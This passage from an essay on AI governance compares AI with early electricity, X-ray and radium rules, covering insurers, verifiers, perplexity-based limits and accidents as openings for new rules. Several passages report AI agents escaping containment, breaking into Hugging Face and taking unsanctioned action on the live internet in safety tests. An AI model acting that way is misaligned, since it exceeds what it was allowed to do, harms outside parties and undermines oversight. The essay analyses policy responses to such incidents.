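Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers agree on a few controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. (Trout now works for AIUC, but says he finished this research before joining.) Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits worried insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout adds that even a crude premium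 discourages some risk-taking if it rises with the scale of a company's activity.

His best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, those estimates imply one incident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude, even though they had very little data.

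Cyber insurance is probably a closer comparison for AI than nuclear insurance, because software and its attackers can both change before a one-year policy runs out, while a reactor changes little from year to year.

### Insurers are leaving

Weil's plan needs insurers to sell the cover, but many are trying not to. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely mentioned AI.

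Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Nobody knows how large a typical claim will be, since a chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Insurers also count on their customers having accidents at different times. If 5,000 companies use the same model and an update makes it give bad legal advice, all 5,000 may claim in the same month. OpenAI has reportedly found cover for up to $300 million, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement.

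CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal. The New York insurers of 1881 also threatened to refuse cover, but they published rules a mill owner could follow to get it. A company that loses its AI cover in 2026 usually has no list of precautions it could take to get it back. A few specialist insurers do offer cover in return for precautions, but generally no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

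A government can force developers to buy insurance more easily than it can force insurers to sell it. Trout's preferred answer is a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own. The Factory Mutuals of New England worked this way, and they enforced their rules better than any other insurers in the electrical case. But an AI mutual would have far fewer members. One of the New England mutuals had 110 by 1851, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A mutual with five members could not spread a large loss widely, and its members would be each other's main competitors. If the companies refused to form one, Trout suggests the government consider making cover compulsory and pushing insurers into a joint pool.

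### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance cannot deal with the worst cases. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 53,000 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A loss that large would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer, so neither would pay for most of the damage, and the premium would not reflect most of the risk.

He suggests sharing the cost. Under an American law of 1957, every reactor operator can be billed for an accident at any one nuclear reactor, and a similar rule would give AI companies a financial interest in each other's precautions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both approaches would raise more money than ordinary insurance, but neither could raise $16 trillion.

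Weil also wants courts to punish near misses. Suppose an escaped agent does $1 million of damage, and a court finds that the same carelessness had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, and Weil would have the court set punitive damages with that figure in mind. The problem is that lawyers would argue over the 1-in-10,000 estimate without any data to settle it.

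Finally, he argues that the same precautions prevent small and large losses. Better containment would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face in July 2026, and would also help against a more dangerous model. This is plausible for agents that escape, but fire insurers also promoted asbestos, and did not have to pay for the harm it caused.

### Inspectors chosen by the companies they inspect

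Another group of proposals leaves the judgement to independent verification organisations, private bodies that would test AI developers against goals the government sets. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and a non-profit called Fathom turned a version of it into model legislation. Weil lists several attempts to put it into law:

| Place | What happened | What a certificate would do |
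|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Meet a legal duty |
| California | SB 813 failed in the 2026 session | Shield the developer from some lawsuits |
| Connecticut | A 2026 law set up a pilot with up to five verifiers | Help the developer in court, without full protection |
| Virginia | The state told a commission to study the idea | Not decided |

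In most of these schemes the developer would choose and pay its verifier. If a verifier with five equally paying clients fails one, and that client moves to a more lenient competitor, the verifier loses a fifth of its income. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Protection from lawsuits makes this conflict of interest worse, because it gives the developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

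Supporters reply that the government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that passes everyone. Weil objects that officials would need to understand AI well enough to catch the verifier's mistakes, and the schemes exist because officials are thought to lack that knowledge. The objection is strong but not decisive, since checking a sample of someone else's tests takes less expertise than designing them all.

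UL had the same conflict of interest after 1917 and still failed about half the products it tested. It could risk upsetting a customer because it had many, and insurers wanted to see its label. AI verifiers would have few customers. They would be more like UL if an insurer or a public body paid them, and CSIS supports verifiers partly because insurers need information about what happens inside AI companies.

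Anthropic says it plans to do something similar without a law. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it intends to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. That would address the problem of access, but not of who can dismiss the evaluators.

### What could be AI's roentgen?

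Radiologists could not enforce an exposure limit until they had a unit that gave the same reading in every hospital. The laws on general-purpose AI count the arithmetic operations used in training, which measures the effort put into a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers report perplexity, which measures the result, namely how well a model predicts text.

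A model first learns by reading an enormous amount of text and guessing what comes next, a stage called pretraining. For each piece of text, it gives every possible next piece a probability. The *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Two simple cases show the scale:

- A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.
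- A model that always gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely answers.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's most recent models score below 0.8. These must be losses, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1, and the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes the measure as log-perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right answer rose from 37% to 45%. Over that seemingly small gain, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and results on open mathematical problems.

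Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

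Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as writing code. A limit on loss alone would therefore be easy to get around. If the limit were 0.75, a company could stop pretraining at 0.76 and use the computing power it had saved for the second stage, making the model better at hacking without changing its loss.

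In 1931 Hermann Wintz similarly complained that X-ray rules based the thickness of lead shielding on the tube's voltage and ignored its current. Voltage and perplexity are both useful to know, but neither is enough on its own to set a limit.

Other candidates include an index from Epoch AI, a research group, and three measures from Anthropic. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks and does pick up skills from the second stage. Anthropic's measures are how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

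All of these except the measure of oversight describe what a model can do or how fast it is improving, not how much danger it creates. A test result that CSIS mentions comes closer to measuring danger. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, about 8%. A standard could cap that rate, but the rate depends heavily on which tests the institute runs, much as the skin erythema dose depended on whose skin was exposed.

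Even a perfect unit would not determine where to set the limit. The X-ray limit was based on what good clinics already achieved, and AI companies that choose their own perplexity limit may be tempted to base it on what they already achieve.

### Accidents as openings for new rules

Some people who work on AI policy think early electricity shows that accidents create short periods in which governments will pass rules they would otherwise avoid. A 2022 comparison of the two technologies makes this argument and advises people to prepare their proposals in advance. Two people with no background in history wrote it in about two weeks, and one of them thought it more likely than not to contain an important error. It wrongly repeats the story that Parliament asked for the British wiring rules of 1882, which the engineers' society had commissioned itself.

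The advice to prepare still holds up well, because in three cases a public harm sped up a law that was already under way. New York already had ordinances requiring wires to be buried when overhead wires killed John Feeks. Congress was already considering the bill that became the 1938 drug law when a poisoned medicine killed more than 100 people. The EU was already amending the AI Act when Grok's fake nude images caused an outcry.

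Companies can also prepare to use an accident to their advantage. Edison used Feeks's death to argue against his rivals' alternating current, and gas companies had reasons to make electricity sound frightening. After a serious AI accident, a company might well propose rules that favor its own models. Rules written in a hurry may also focus too narrowly on the last accident. New York pulled down its dangerous street wires, but people kept getting shocks from faulty appliances at home for decades.

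Slow and scattered harm may never create an opening for new safety standards. No single event turned the public against shoe-shop X-rays, and there may be no such event if chatbots make their users lonely or dependent.

### How AI differs from wiring, X-rays and radium

The table gives the main differences and their likely effect on the delay before effective rules.

| | Older technologies | General-purpose AI | Likely effect on the delay |
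|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Radium paint worked the same way in 1941 as in 1913 | New models every few months | Longer |
| Who can stop the practice | Thousands of householders, shops and clinics | The provider, for every user at once | Shorter, except for models that people can download |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly workers and customers | Often outsiders as well | Longer |
| Evidence of the cause | Charred wires, radium in bone, or none | Logs of what an agent did | Shorter, if victims can see the logs |
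| Size of one failure | One building or one workplace | Thousands of users at once | Longer for insurance, perhaps shorter for laws |
| Whether people can recover | Society could, even when victims could not | Perhaps not, in the worst cases | Rules would have to come first |

The pace of change is the most serious obstacle to a numerical limit. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. Europe's first technical standard for its AI Act took 41 months, enough time for more than three such improvements. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. A standard for how companies test and contain their models would go out of date more slowly than a numerical limit for any one model, which may be one reason most AI standards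 deal with process.

The largest advantage with general-purpose AI is central control, because a provider can alter a hosted model overnight. Most older American homes, by contrast, still lacked grounded sockets long after the wiring code required them in new homes, because each owner had to pay an electrician. In June 2026 the US government used a single order to get Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order would not have worked if people had already downloaded copies, because nobody can recall those.

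Evidence is also better in principle for AI agents, because their actions leave a record, while an X-ray of a child's foot did not. OpenAI found its Medicare breach by searching old records. But OpenAI holds the records, and outsiders have little power to demand them. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI at the time of the break-in, has asked for a full log of what the agents did. OpenAI has not agreed, according to CSIS.

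### Adapting as AI spreads, or acting before anyone is hurt

Some researchers expect society to have enough time to adjust to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and institutions change the way they work, which takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The early history of electricity supports this view. Forty years after electricity was first sold, only about a third of American homes had it, and householders benefited from rules that insurers had worked out in mills. Insurers' retreat from AI may also slow its use, since CSIS expects many businesses to treat uninsurable activities as forbidden.

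ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, which weakens the comparison, though asking a chatbot for a recipe is much less risky than letting an agent run a hospital. The incidents of 2026 are a stronger objection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills, and one of them was an unreleased model, so the harm reached an outsider without any customer having adopted that model.

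The opposite view is that, for some harms, waiting for the first injury would be too late. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat building the most powerful systems like blasting with dynamite, where the person doing it pays for the damage however careful they were, but concedes that nobody could sue over human extinction. Pachocki thinks that developers have to slow down before they are certain it is necessary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on safely at full speed "for much longer".

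People who write rules before anyone has been injured have to guess which harm to prevent. The X-ray committee of 1934 had nearly four decades of injuries to study and still chose a limit suited to preventing burns, not cancer. Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Britain's institute, for example, caught AI agents acting without permission before any had done serious damage.
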